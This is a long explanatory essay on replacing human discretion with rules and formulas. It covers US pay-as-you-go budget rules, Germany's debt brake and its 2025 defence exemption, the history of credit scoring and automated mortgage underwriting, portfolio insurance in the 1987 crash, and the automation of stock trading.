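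In 2013, unlike under PAYGO, people who could block a cancellation of the automatic cuts preferred the cuts to the alternatives on offer. Many House Republicans disliked the defence cuts but cared more about lowering spending. Obama had promised to veto any bill that cancelled the cuts without replacing them, because he wanted a replacement that included higher taxes on the rich, which Republicans refused. The cuts were also small enough to carry out. Official forecasts already assumed them, so a party that wanted to cancel them had to explain where the money would come from.

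None of this applied in 2025. Republicans did not want to undo their own tax law, and Democrats did not want to cut Medicare to punish them for it. Senate rules generally keep PAYGO exclusions out of tax bills that pass by a simple majority, so Republicans needed some Democratic votes to erase the balance later. Democrats could have refused, but the clause erasing the balance was part of a bill to reopen the government, and blocking it would have made them partly responsible for cuts they opposed.

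### Germany's debt brake

Germany put its limit in the constitution, where an ordinary majority cannot remove it. The old rule had let the federal government borrow as much as it invested, and more if the economy was out of balance, which governments often judged to be the case. In 2009, after the financial crisis had sharply increased debt, the two largest parties agreed on a stricter rule. Lucke and Meyer (2026) compare the new rule to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

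The debt brake, or *Schuldenbremse*, limits the federal government's structural deficit, the part not due to the ups and downs of the economy, to 0.35 per cent of national output. A cyclical adjustment lets it borrow more in a slump and less in a boom. Leaving out some smaller corrections, the calculation is:

permitted borrowing = 0.35% of output − 0.2 × output gap

The output gap is in euros, and 0.2 is roughly how much the federal budget worsens for each euro of lost output. With output of €4,500 billion, the basic allowance is about €16 billion. If output is 2 per cent below potential, the gap is −€90 billion and the government may borrow another €18 billion, for a total of €34 billion. If output is 2 per cent above potential, the government must run a surplus of about €2 billion. The adjustment lets automatic stabilizers work, but it depends on the same uncertain estimates of potential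 output as the Taylor rule.

A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, but they must also adopt a plan to repay the extra debt. The Bundestag used this escape clause each year from 2020 to 2022, first for the pandemic and then also for the energy crisis.

In early 2022 Olaf Scholz's new coalition moved €60 billion of unused borrowing rights from the 2021 pandemic budget to a climate fund, to spend in later years. The opposition Christian Democrats sued, and on 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the transfer void for three reasons. It held that the government had not properly explained how the climate spending would help overcome the pandemic emergency, that a government could not save borrowing rights from one year's emergency for use in another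 year, and that parliament had passed the change after the budget year had ended.

Soon after the ruling, the government froze new spending commitments, retroactively suspended the debt limit for 2023, and ended its subsidy for electric cars with about a day's notice. Farmers drove tractors into Berlin to protest a plan to cut their fuel subsidies. In November 2024, Scholz wanted to declare another emergency to pay for aid to Ukraine. His finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused, and the coalition broke up.

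### An exemption for defence

The Christian Democrats campaigned in the February 2025 election on keeping the debt brake. Within weeks of their victory, their leader, Friedrich Merz, proposed loosening it. Doubts about American protection had made rearmament urgent. In the incoming Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left Party would together hold over a third of the seats, enough to block the constitutional amendment he needed, so Merz had the outgoing Bundestag pass it in March.

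*Reform der Schuldenbremse* (Dullien, 2026) lists three changes to Germany's borrowing rules. The federal government can borrow without limit for defence spending above 1 per cent of national output. A separate fund can borrow €500 billion over 12 years for infrastructure and climate protection. The states can together run a structural deficit of 0.35 per cent of output. Before this reform, the states could borrow only in downturns, natural disasters and exceptional emergencies, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (2025).

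The limit still applies to everything else, but governments can easily move money between categories. If a government used to spend €10 billion of its ordinary budget on roads and now pays for them from the special fund, it can spend that €10 billion on something else without building any more roads. *Public finances* (2026), by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, reports that the exempt borrowing is closing budget gaps and paying for other measures. The Bundesbank still considers a temporary increase in borrowing for defence and infrastructure reasonable, but is more worried about a permanent one. It expects a deficit of around 5 per cent of output by 2028, and its *Outlook for public finances based on the three-stage approach* warns that debt could rise from 63.5 per cent of output in 2025 to almost 90 per cent by 2040. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a pro-market think tank, argues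 that the debt brake stops imposing discipline when central tasks of the state are permanently exempt.

The coalition agreement between Merz's party and the Social Democrats promised an expert commission on a more lasting reform. The commission started work in September 2025, and the government originally hoped to have a reform by the end of that year. Reuters' *Germany's debt brake reform fails to advance* (2026) cited a newspaper report in April that the members could not agree and would offer only non-binding ideas. In early June, Stern's *Presse* (2026) cited another report that the commission was proposing a flexible model after all. By 8 July the commission apparently still had no common position, and the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, was to receive three different proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026).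 A week later Merz called the hurdles to another amendment before the next election extremely high, according to dpa-AFX's *Merz* (2026). The coalition parties were also divided, and in August the Bundesbank noted that the commission's report was not yet available.

On 27 November 2026 the Bundestag approved a record budget for 2027, with borrowing of €210 billion, according to Euronews' *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn* (2026). That is about 13 times the basic allowance of 0.35 per cent of GDP under Germany's debt brake. But the brake still constrains the ordinary budget. The Bundesbank finds that the government's plans need substantial savings to comply from 2028, most of which the government has yet to specify.

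Leaders often find it easier to take a decision back by granting exemptions from a rule than by repealing it. Merz could say that he had kept the debt brake, and Congress can still say that new laws must be paid for. Exemptions also let leaders choose who escapes the rule. Some of those choices are sensible; a country that suddenly has to rearm may well be right to borrow for it. But those left out, like the nursery programmes in 2013, have to live with a rule that more powerful interests no longer have a reason to change.

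### Bills that never appear

Defenders of such rules reply that a list of waivers leaves out the rules' main benefit. Legislators may drop or shrink many expensive bills because they know they would have to pay for them. Suppose they want to pass 100 unfunded bills, the rule deters them from passing 60, and they pass the other 40 with exclusions. The record would show 40 exclusions and no sequester, just as it would if the rule had no effect and there had only been 40 such bills. The Congressional Research Service's totals therefore cannot show that PAYGO is useless, because they cover only the laws that passed.

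Events in the 1990s partly support this defence. While the first pay-as-you-go rule was in force and the budget was in deficit, Congress mostly paid for new tax cuts and benefits. After the rule expired, Congress added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare in 2003, at an expected cost of about $400 billion over ten years, and paid for little of it. But voters and both parties worried more about deficits in the early 1990s, so Congress might have restrained itself without a rule. Congress had also begun to evade the rule before it expired, once the budget was in surplus.

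The defence is weaker for the 2010 Act. A threat deters people only if they think it might happen, and members of Congress have seen every PAYGO sequester cancelled. The Congressional Budget Office set out the possible cuts in a letter in May 2025, and Congress passed the tax law in July anyway. The Act may still discourage smaller bills, whose sponsors can't count on the next government funding law to cancel the cuts. However, the House and Senate also have their own pay-as-you-go rules, so it is hard to attribute any such effect to the Act.

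The effects of the German debt brake are clearer. Scholz's government gave up spending it had already planned. German debt fell from about 80 per cent of output in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019, though low interest rates and steady growth probably explain much of this. A limit on borrowing discourages useful projects as well as wasteful ones, and critics blame the brake for some of the country's worn-out bridges and railways.

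Comparing governments with stricter and looser rules is a better test, because it can pick up decisions that leave no record. The economist James Poterba compared American states, nearly all of which have some kind of balanced budget rule, during the fiscal troubles of the late 1980s and early 1990s. For every $100 of unexpected deficit, states with strict rules cut spending by about $44 within the year, and states with weak rules by about $17. Some of the difference may be due to voters, since thrifty voters are more likely to choose both strict rules and quick cuts. Many of the strict rules were in state constitutions, so the result supports a limit like Germany's more than one that Congress can override with a single clause.

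## Credit scores in place of the loan officer

Executives who adopt credit scoring at a lender mostly limit their staff, whereas legislators who adopt a budget rule limit themselves or their successors. A credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Lenders can use it to decide thousands of applications without anyone considering the applicants individually.

Credit scoring replaced a mixture of loan officers' personal judgement and fairly crude rules. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the scoring company Fair Isaac, quotes rules of thumb that American lenders exchanged in the 1950s, such as taking at least a third of a car's price up front and allowing no more than 24 months to pay the rest. Many lenders also refused whole groups of people, which the trade called blackballing.

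### How a scorecard works

To build a scoring model, analysts take samples of repaid loans and loans that went bad from a lender's old files, and record what the lender knew about each borrower at the time of the application. Then they look for answers that were more common in one group than in the other. If 90 per cent of the borrowers who repaid owned their homes and only 20 per cent of the others did, home ownership is useful for predicting repayment. A typical model uses between eight and fifteen characteristics, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Each possible answer is worth a number of points, and an applicant's score is the total for their answers.

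The points below come from a sample scorecard that Fair Isaac printed in a 1977 newsletter. The applicant is invented.

| Question | Applicant's answer | Points | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 6 | 38 | 30 to 52 |
| Finance company loans | None | 22 | 0 to 22 |
| Department store accounts | One | 15 | 10 to 26 |
| Years at address | 8 | 42 | 30 to 42 |
| Bank accounts | Checking and savings | 34 | 10 to 34 |
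| Monthly income | $900 | 47 | 30 to 59 |
| Worst credit bureau rating | Nothing bad | 16 | −40 to 16 |
| Credit inquiries in six months | Two | −2 | −10 to 10 |
| Total | | 212 | |

To turn the total into a prediction, the lender needs a scale. Fair Isaac usually set its scales so that 20 more points doubled the odds of repayment:

log₂(odds) = score/20 − c

The odds are the number of good loans for each bad one, and c is a constant that fixes where the scale starts. Because the points stand for logarithms, adding points multiplies the odds. On one scale from the 1970s, scores from 200 to 219 meant about ten good loans for each bad one, and scores from 220 to 239 meant about twenty. If the sample card used that scale, the applicant would have about one chance in 11 of defaulting. One bad mark at the credit bureau would have cut the score by 29 points to 183, where the odds are five to one.

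Management then chooses a cut-off, the lowest score at which the lender will approve a loan. Suppose 10,000 people apply, a repaid loan earns the lender $100, and a default costs it $1,000.

| Cut-off | Loans approved | Defaults | Default rate (%) | Profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 3,670 | 70 | 1.9 | 290,000 |
| 220 | 5,770 | 170 | 2.9 | 390,000 |
| 200 | 7,970 | 370 | 4.6 | 390,000 |
| 180 | 9,170 | 570 | 6.2 | 290,000 |

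The lender makes the same profit with a cut-off of 200 or 220, so it has little reason to prefer either. But the lower cut-off would give loans to another 2,200 people, including the applicant with 212 points, and 2,000 of them would repay. Calvin Bradford, a fair lending consultant, similarly objects in Community Investments' *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that most of the people a cut-off excludes would not have defaulted. Most people whom a cautious loan officer turns away would not have defaulted either, although nobody can count them.

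Lenders usually allow some overrides. In a low-side override, an officer approves someone below the cut-off, and in a high-side override, the officer refuses someone above it. Overrides let staff use information that the scorecard leaves out, such as a job offer, but they also make favouritism possible again. In 1999 the US Justice Department settled a discrimination case against Deposit Guaranty, a Mississippi bank that used credit scores but let its officers override them freely. Paul Smith, a lawyer for the American Bankers Association, wrote in Community Investments that the violations came from ignoring the scores. He wrote that the successor bank's remedy included limiting who could override a score and reviewing each override.

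A scorecard also has a gap in its data that is hard to fix, because the lender knows how its approved loans turned out but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If officers once turned away nearly everyone from a certain neighbourhood, the files contain few records of good borrowers from there. Bill Fair, one of Fair Isaac's founders, readily acknowledged that scoring could perpetuate existing inequalities by repeating established patterns.

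### A product few lenders wanted

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac had worked in operations research, the use of mathematics to improve decisions in large organisations, at the Stanford Research Institute. They started Fair Isaac in 1956. When they offered their scoring idea to fifty of the largest American consumer lenders, only one replied, a subsidiary of the American Investment Company, which made small loans to households. In 1958 Fair Isaac delivered two scorecards, one for the St. Louis area and one for Louisiana. By 1969 seven regional cards covered the lender's 800 or so offices.

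Most lenders had sensible reasons to hesitate over credit scoring. Defaults cost them far less than processing applications and chasing late payments. In 1953, for example, the National City Bank of New York lost only 0.3 per cent of its average loan balances. Many lenders also believed that good collection work mattered more than picking the right borrowers. Scoring also required them to keep old records they would rather have thrown away.

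A scorecard was also expensive, at about $32,000 in 1976. Fair Isaac could seldom prove how much a lender would save on bad debts, so it found a saving that was easier to count. It arranged the card so that clerks first added up the points from the application form. If the subtotal was very high or very low, they could decide without buying a credit report, which cost about $1.25. A lender had to skip 25,600 reports to recover the price of one scorecard. A national retailer could do that fairly quickly, but a small-town bank making 800 loans a year never could.

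Large retailers were therefore among the most eager customers. Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order chain that made about half its sales on credit, signed its first contract in 1960 and eventually used 26 regional scorecards. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers used credit scoring.

Lenders took twenty years to automate, which suggests that competition was not forcing them to at first. That pressure seems to have become strong only later, once scoring helped lenders find new customers as well as screen applicants.

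### Whose judgement it replaced

A better explanation for the early sales is that head offices wanted more control over their branches. An executive who told hundreds of loan officers to lend more, or to reduce losses, could not know how each would interpret the instruction. With a scorecard, head office could change the cut-off score and expect every branch to apply it the same way. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) explains that managers could use the system to make the same number of loans with fewer defaults, or to lend more without raising the default rate.

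The executives still decided how much risk to take, which loans to offer and when to replace the scorecard. They could also check on their staff more easily, because an officer who approved someone below the cut-off now left a record. In her later history, Poon notes that Fair Isaac did not design the card to replace clerks, and branches did still need someone to ask the questions and add up the points. But they had less need for staff who were paid for their judgment of borrowers.

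Scoring eventually cut costs a great deal. A model is expensive to build, but applying it to a few million applicants costs little more than applying it to a few hundred. The Federal Reserve Board doubts that lenders could have offered so many small credit card balances at today's interest rates without scoring. It also points out that judgement remains the only practical way to assess multimillion-dollar business loans, which are few and vary too much for a standard formula. This pattern fits an explanation based on volume, in which lenders kept human judgement where each decision involved enough money to pay for it.

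### A law against prejudice that helped the formula

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Act's supporters did not set out to promote credit scoring. Leonor Sullivan, who led the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, said lenders should judge a person on their own creditworthiness rather than on loss statistics for a group.

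Older people gave Congress some of the clearest complaints. A retired man from New Jersey accepted an invitation to apply for a MasterCharge card. He had an income of over $14,000, $50,000 in securities, an apartment with no mortgage and almost no debt, but the bank refused him because he was retired. Here the harm came from a blanket rule, and a loan officer with more discretion might have approved him.

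Montgomery Ward's credit manager used this kind of case to defend scoring. He told Congress that no single characteristic could cause a refusal under the company's system, because strength in one answer could offset weakness in another. Under a blackball rule, one wrong answer was enough to refuse an applicant. He asked Congress to let lenders use any characteristic that predicted repayment, including age and marital status. Congress mostly refused, and lenders that used scoring had to leave out the banned characteristics like all other lenders.

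But the law also helped scoring, because it exposed lenders to lawsuits in which they might have to explain their decisions. The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which put the Act into effect, divided credit systems into two kinds. A system could be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Any other system counted as judgmental. Skanderson and Ritter (2014), in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*, list four conditions for the first category:

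- Analysts must derive the system from data on people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
- It must assess creditworthiness for a legitimate business purpose.
- They must develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender must test it again from time to time and adjust it if it no longer predicts well.

An experienced loan officer cannot meet these conditions, however good her record. The regulation still allowed her judgement, but it gave a qualifying system two advantages. Only a qualifying system may use an applicant's age directly as a predictor, and it must not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than younger ones. A lender using such a system can also more easily show a court that it had a business reason for its decisions.

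In response to the Act, *Banking*, the American Bankers Association's magazine, told banks with many consumer loans in 1976 that if they did not use point scoring they "had better start doing so – fast, and well". Bob Sanderson, who worked at Fair Isaac, later said the Act had been a real benefit to the company because it pushed reluctant lenders into scoring. This is the kind of accountability pressure Porter describes. But the Act probably sped up a change that had already begun. An internal Fair Isaac history dates lenders' warmer attitude to scoring to about 1972, two years before Congress passed the Act.

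### One score for every lender

Each early scorecard was built for one lender's customers and might fail for another's. In 1989 Fair Isaac introduced a general score, now known as the FICO score, which used only the records of credit bureaus, companies that collect borrowers' payment histories from thousands of lenders. Any lender could buy the score, even for people who had never been its customers. The most common version runs from 300 to 850. According to Fair Isaac figures reported by the Federal Reserve Board, about 40 per cent of new accounts had serious repayment problems among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1 per cent among those scoring 760 or more.

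A general score made competition much stronger. A card company could now pick out creditworthy people in a city where it had no branch and post them an offer. A local bank that relied on knowing its customers could still use its own judgement, but it could lose its best borrowers.

Mortgage lenders adopted credit scoring late, giving it a central role only in 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, recommended using FICO scores. Freddie Mac advised a basic review of borrowers above 660, a fuller one for those between 620 and 660, and particular caution below 620. The same year it launched Loan Prospector, a program that weighed the score along with the borrower's income, debts and down payment. Fannie Mae followed with Desktop Underwriter. By 2002 lenders made about two-thirds of home mortgages through these or similar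 systems, according to *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the blog Credit Slips. Fannie Mae, which had its own product to promote, reported that lenders who used automated underwriting with customers saved about $1,300 a loan, according to Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002).

This time the lenders' executives lost discretion as well. Freddie Mac insisted that Loan Prospector never denied a mortgage, which was technically true. Through the program, Freddie Mac asked for more documents on riskier loans, or offered to buy them for an extra fee. A lender could also ignore the result and keep the loan on its own books, but a lender that needed to sell its mortgages to fund new ones could not do that often.

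### Did the formula choose better?

In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn published the best-known comparison of automated and human mortgage underwriting. They used about a thousand loans that Freddie Mac had bought in the early 1990s under a programme for lower-income borrowers. Human underwriters reviewed the files again, and the researchers ran the same files through Loan Prospector. Because all the loans had already been made, the researchers could see which ones had defaulted. The underwriters would have accepted about 52 per cent of the loans, and the 2000 version of the program about 87 per cent. The loans the program accepted also defaulted less often than those the underwriters accepted.

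This is strong evidence because it compares both methods on the same files and checks them against actual outcomes. But every loan in the sample had already passed some lender's review, so the study provides little evidence about people whom every lender had turned down. Another weakness is that Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* noted that the result could affect class-action lawsuits against the company and Fannie Mae.

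Congress asked the Federal Reserve for a broader study of all kinds of consumer credit. Its researchers took about 300,000 anonymous credit records from June 2003 and checked how the same people had paid by December 2004. Credit records do not include race, so the researchers matched the records with Social Security data to identify it. When they ranked everyone from 0 to 100 by credit score, black people averaged about 26, Hispanic people 38, and white and Asian people 54 to 55.

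The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted repayment or just stood in for race. Within each racial group, people with higher scores defaulted less. The researchers also rebuilt their model using only the records of non-Hispanic white people, so that no factor could gain weight by identifying race, and the results hardly changed. Black borrowers defaulted somewhat more often than others with the same score. The Federal Reserve Board therefore had good grounds to reject the claim that scores are mainly a disguised measure of race. But a prediction can be accurate and still reflect earlier unfairness. A family with little inherited wealth is more likely to miss a payment after losing a job, which lowers its score. The researchers also could not determine how loan officers would have treated the same people, because no one had recorded the officers' opinions.

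### What happened at 620

Even when a score predicts well, a cut-off can change how carefully people look at an application. Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found an example in a 2010 paper on subprime mortgages, which went to riskier borrowers. They concentrated on loans made between 2001 and 2006 with little proof of income. There were roughly twice as many loans just above a score of 620 as just below it, and those just above were 10 to 25 per cent more likely to default, even though borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost identical.

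Keys and his co-authors attributed this to securitisation, in which lenders sell loans to be bundled into bonds. Investors were more willing to buy loans with scores of at least 620. A lender who expected to sell a loan had less reason to check things the investors would not see, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Below 620 the lender might have to keep the loan, so it took more care and turned down more of the bad risks.

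Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this explanation, arguing that lenders had adopted 620 as their own screening rule after advice from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the 1990s. A lender that looks harder at people below 620 will get fewer defaults among them, whether or not it sells the loans. In data that included loans the lenders had kept, Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in defaults at 620 even where the chance of selling a loan did not jump. Keys and his co-authors replied that their result still held for subprime loans with little documentation, where they thought the incentive to be careless was strongest.

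Bubb and Kaufman's evidence makes the jump at 620 an unreliable measure of how much damage securitisation did. However, both sides of the debate agree that officers still reviewed applications above and below 620, but less carefully above it. Freddie Mac had suggested that lenders take extra care with scores below 620, and many lenders came to treat a score above it as a reason to take less care.

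### Reasons, appeals and a rival score

American borrowers first regained the right to an explanation. Since the 1976 amendments, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Fair Isaac's scores come with up to four reason codes, such as "amount owed on accounts is too high". An applicant can use these to correct an error in her credit record or to improve her chances next time. But receiving the reasons does not entitle her to have anyone reconsider the decision, and a lender can produce them as automatically as the score.

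The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. After a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan, she asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general description, and argued that it merely supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. This left a gap in her protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

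On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such a decision is lawful only under certain exceptions, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. Where consent or a contract is the basis, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The court looked at how much the lender relied on the score in practice, so a bank cannot avoid the rule by having an employee sign each refusal. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers did not rely on the score alone. If so, the ruling will change less than it first appears to, but an outsider would find SCHUFA's claim hard to check.

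The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can oversee them and disregard or reverse a result. People can also ask the lender to explain the system's role in a decision. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether a simple scorecard like those of 1958 counts as AI under the Act.

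A right to human review restores judgement only if the reviewer has the time, the information and the authority to reach a different answer. Some lenders provide human review without being legally required to. Skanderson and Ritter describe card issuers that automatically approve the strongest applications, automatically refuse the weakest and leave the marginal ones to staff. This seems sensible, since a few points either way are weak evidence about a borrower near the cut-off.

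The most heated American dispute over scoring in 2025 and 2026 was about which company should calculate the score. The three big credit bureaus own a rival to FICO called VantageScore. In July 2025 Bill Pulte, who heads the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders could use it for the mortgages they sell to the two companies. A trial with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and on 4 September he opened the scheme to all lenders. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that 37 per cent of the conventional applications created in Desktop Underwriter that month included a VantageScore. Pulte accused FICO of abusing a monopoly and said it had raised its price per score by 1,800 per cent since 2020.

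More competition may well make credit scores cheaper, but it does not return any decisions to loan officers. Fannie Mae did not return any either when it dropped its minimum score of 620 in November 2025 for loans submitted through Desktop Underwriter. The program evaluates the whole application using its own formula instead.

Lenders can also now choose which of the two scores to submit. Until October 2026 they had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge for risk. Now lenders look up both scores in the same fee table. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, and a lender can save these borrowers money by submitting the higher score. If many lenders do this, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will collect too little for the risk they take and may have to raise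 fees for everyone. The Korea Daily's *Mortgage Credit Scoring* (2026) warned in November that the competition could make borrowing more expensive.

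## Trading by algorithm

Lenders adopted credit scoring slowly, mainly to cut costs and control their branches. Share traders have had less choice about automating, because a trader who is a fraction of a second slower than a rival can lose money on the same trade. In the 1980s, however, pension funds adopted the first trading formula that would play a large part in a crash. They did so because they feared selling too late, and the formula had little to do with speed.

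### Insurance by formula

Many American pension funds wanted to own more shares while prices were rising, without bearing the whole loss if prices fell. They could have bought put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price. Portfolio insurance imitated a put option through trading, mostly in stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index of shares such as the S&P 500. A fund that has sold futures makes money on them when the index falls, which offsets losses on the shares it owns.

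Suppose a fund has $100 million of shares, and their value can rise or fall by $10 million in each of two periods. The fund wants to finish with at least $95 million. Under the formula, the fund starts by selling futures on half its shares. If the shares fall to $90 million, it loses $10 million on them and gains $5 million on the futures, leaving it with $95 million. It then sells futures on the other half, so the futures offset any later gain or loss on the shares. If the shares rise to $110 million, the fund has $105 million after its loss on the futures, and it buys the futures back.

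| Value of the shares ($m) | Fund without insurance ($m) | Fund with insurance ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, then 110, then 120 | 120 | 115 |
| 100, then 110, then 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 100, then 90, then 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 100, then 90, then 80 | 80 | 95 |

The insurance costs $5 million in the first three cases and saves $15 million in the last. However, the fund has to be able to sell when its shares are worth $90 million. If they drop straight from $100 million to $80 million, the fund finishes with $90 million and the guarantee fails. Funds using the formula also sell after a fall and buy after a rise, so if many use it, they will push prices further in the direction they are already going.

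Selling low and buying high loses money, but the losses were supposed to be smaller than the price of a put, a member of the official inquiry into the crash explains in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. The inquiry, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, found that funds with portfolio insurance typically put more of their money into shares, expecting to be able to sell quickly. Each fund's plan was reasonable if few others had the same one, but the amount under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion.

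### The crash of October 1987

A typical formula called for a fund to sell over 20 per cent of its portfolio after a 10 per cent fall in the market. Prices fell by about that much between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, after bad trade figures and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for company takeovers. By Friday evening the formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

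On Monday 19 October portfolio insurers sold futures heavily in Chicago from the opening. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the prices of futures and shares, bought the cheap futures and sold shares in New York, spreading the fall from Chicago to New York. One institution also sold shares directly, in 13 batches of almost $100 million each. Financial History (2018) identifies it as the General Motors pension fund, whose manager, Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, stopped selling at about 2 pm. By then the New York Stock Exchange's order system was running so late that arbitrageurs were giving up on it, and prices in the two markets diverged. The Dow Jones index closed down 22.6 per cent and S&P 500 futures 29 per cent.

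The worst moment for the financial system came around midday on Tuesday, when there were few buyers in either market and rumours were spreading that clearing houses would fail. At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading. Most portfolio insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. It fell almost 100 points in the half hour after futures reopened, and recovered only when large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

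How much of the fall the formulas caused is still disputed. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms gave them a prominent role, and estimated that they called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales within a few days, far more than the funds managed to sell. The CFTC (1988), which regulates futures, rejected the theory of a downward spiral. It argued that the interaction of futures and shares caused at most a brief, limited adjustment, which followed from a change in what investors thought shares were worth. The CFTC had some interest in this conclusion, since insurers did most of their selling in the markets it supervised. But David Ruder (1988), who chaired the SEC, which regulates the stock market, also gave panic a large role. He called institutional selling the largest direct cause of the fall at Monday's opening, and attributed most of what followed to panic selling and a shortage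 of buyers.

Portfolio insurers sold roughly $6 billion of shares and futures on Monday, about 15 per cent of the total in New York and Chicago. That is too little to explain the whole crash, and markets also fell steeply in countries where few funds used the strategy. But the insurers had to sell at any price, and other investors knew it, so their effect was probably larger than their share of trading. Most pension funds soon dropped portfolio insurance, since it had failed in exactly the conditions it was designed for and they needed nobody's permission to stop.

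### From the trading floor to the matching engine

In 1987 people still made most trades on the New York Stock Exchange face to face. Each stock had a specialist, a dealer with the sole right to run its market and a duty to keep it orderly. Brokers on the floor judged when to offer parts of a large order. Over the next twenty years the exchange moved most of this work to a matching engine, a computer that pairs buyers with sellers, normally by best price and then by time of arrival.

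Electronic venues such as Instinet and Island took business from the older exchanges in the 1990s. In 2001 American exchanges finished switching from fractions to decimals, which cut the smallest step in share prices from a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, to one cent. Dealers earned less from the gap between buying and selling prices, and a rival could get ahead of them by offering a penny more. Investors increasingly used programs to split large orders into small pieces.

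Regulation then made it hard for an exchange to stay manual. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, barred trading venues from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. The rule protected only prices that a computer could trade on immediately, so other venues could ignore a price that depended on a person's reply. The New York Stock Exchange therefore had to automate or let them bypass it.

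The New York Stock Exchange introduced its Hybrid Market in late 2006 and early 2007 to let computers execute orders while keeping people on the floor. According to an insider's account in Markets Media, this took over two years of work and more than 200 software releases. The exchange wanted to avoid what had happened in London in 1986, when, by the same account, the trading floor lasted two weeks after electronic trading began. The New York floor survived, but the exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from about 80 per cent at the start of 2005 to about 25 per cent in late 2009.

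In *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011), Hendershott and Moulton compared trading before and after the change. The time to execute an ordinary order fell from 10 seconds to less than one. Prices became more efficient, with less random noise, but trading also came with a wider bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can immediately sell and buy. Hendershott and Moulton attribute the wider spread to adverse selection, the risk that whoever accepts a dealer's price knows something the dealer doesn't. A specialist with ten seconds to think could avoid some of the resulting losses.

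People on the floor also dealt with each other every day, so a broker who took advantage of a colleague could expect to face consequences later. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* links the fall in floor activity to less cooperation, higher trading costs and more short-lived price swings.

An earlier step towards automation had instead lowered trading costs. Until 2003 specialists published the best available prices by hand. The exchange then automated the task for a few shares at a time over several months, so economists could compare shares that had switched with those that had not. Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that the change increased algorithmic trading and, for large companies, narrowed spreads and reduced adverse selection.

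These results are compatible if the effect of automation depends on whose reactions it speeds up. In 2003 automation gave traders quicker feedback, so those offering prices could update them before someone took advantage of outdated ones. The Hybrid Market mainly made it quicker to accept a price somebody else had posted. In the long run small investors have clearly gained from cheaper trading, although some of the savings came from decimal prices and competition between venues.

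### The race to trade on a stale price

Suppose a trading firm is offering to sell a share at £10.01 when news raises the share's value to £10.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, and its rivals send messages to accept it. The exchange's matching engine handles messages one at a time. If the firm has five equally fast rivals, it has one chance in six of cancelling first. Otherwise it loses 4 pence a share, even though everyone saw the news at the same moment. It will charge a wider spread all day to cover such losses.

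*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that the race for speed results from a flaw in the design of exchanges. The paper compares S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Over periods of a minute or more the two prices move together almost perfectly, but over a thousandth of a second they are hardly correlated at all. Whenever one price has moved and the other has not, the fastest trader can profit by trading at the out-of-date price. As equipment got faster, the time these opportunities typically lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit available from each one barely changed.

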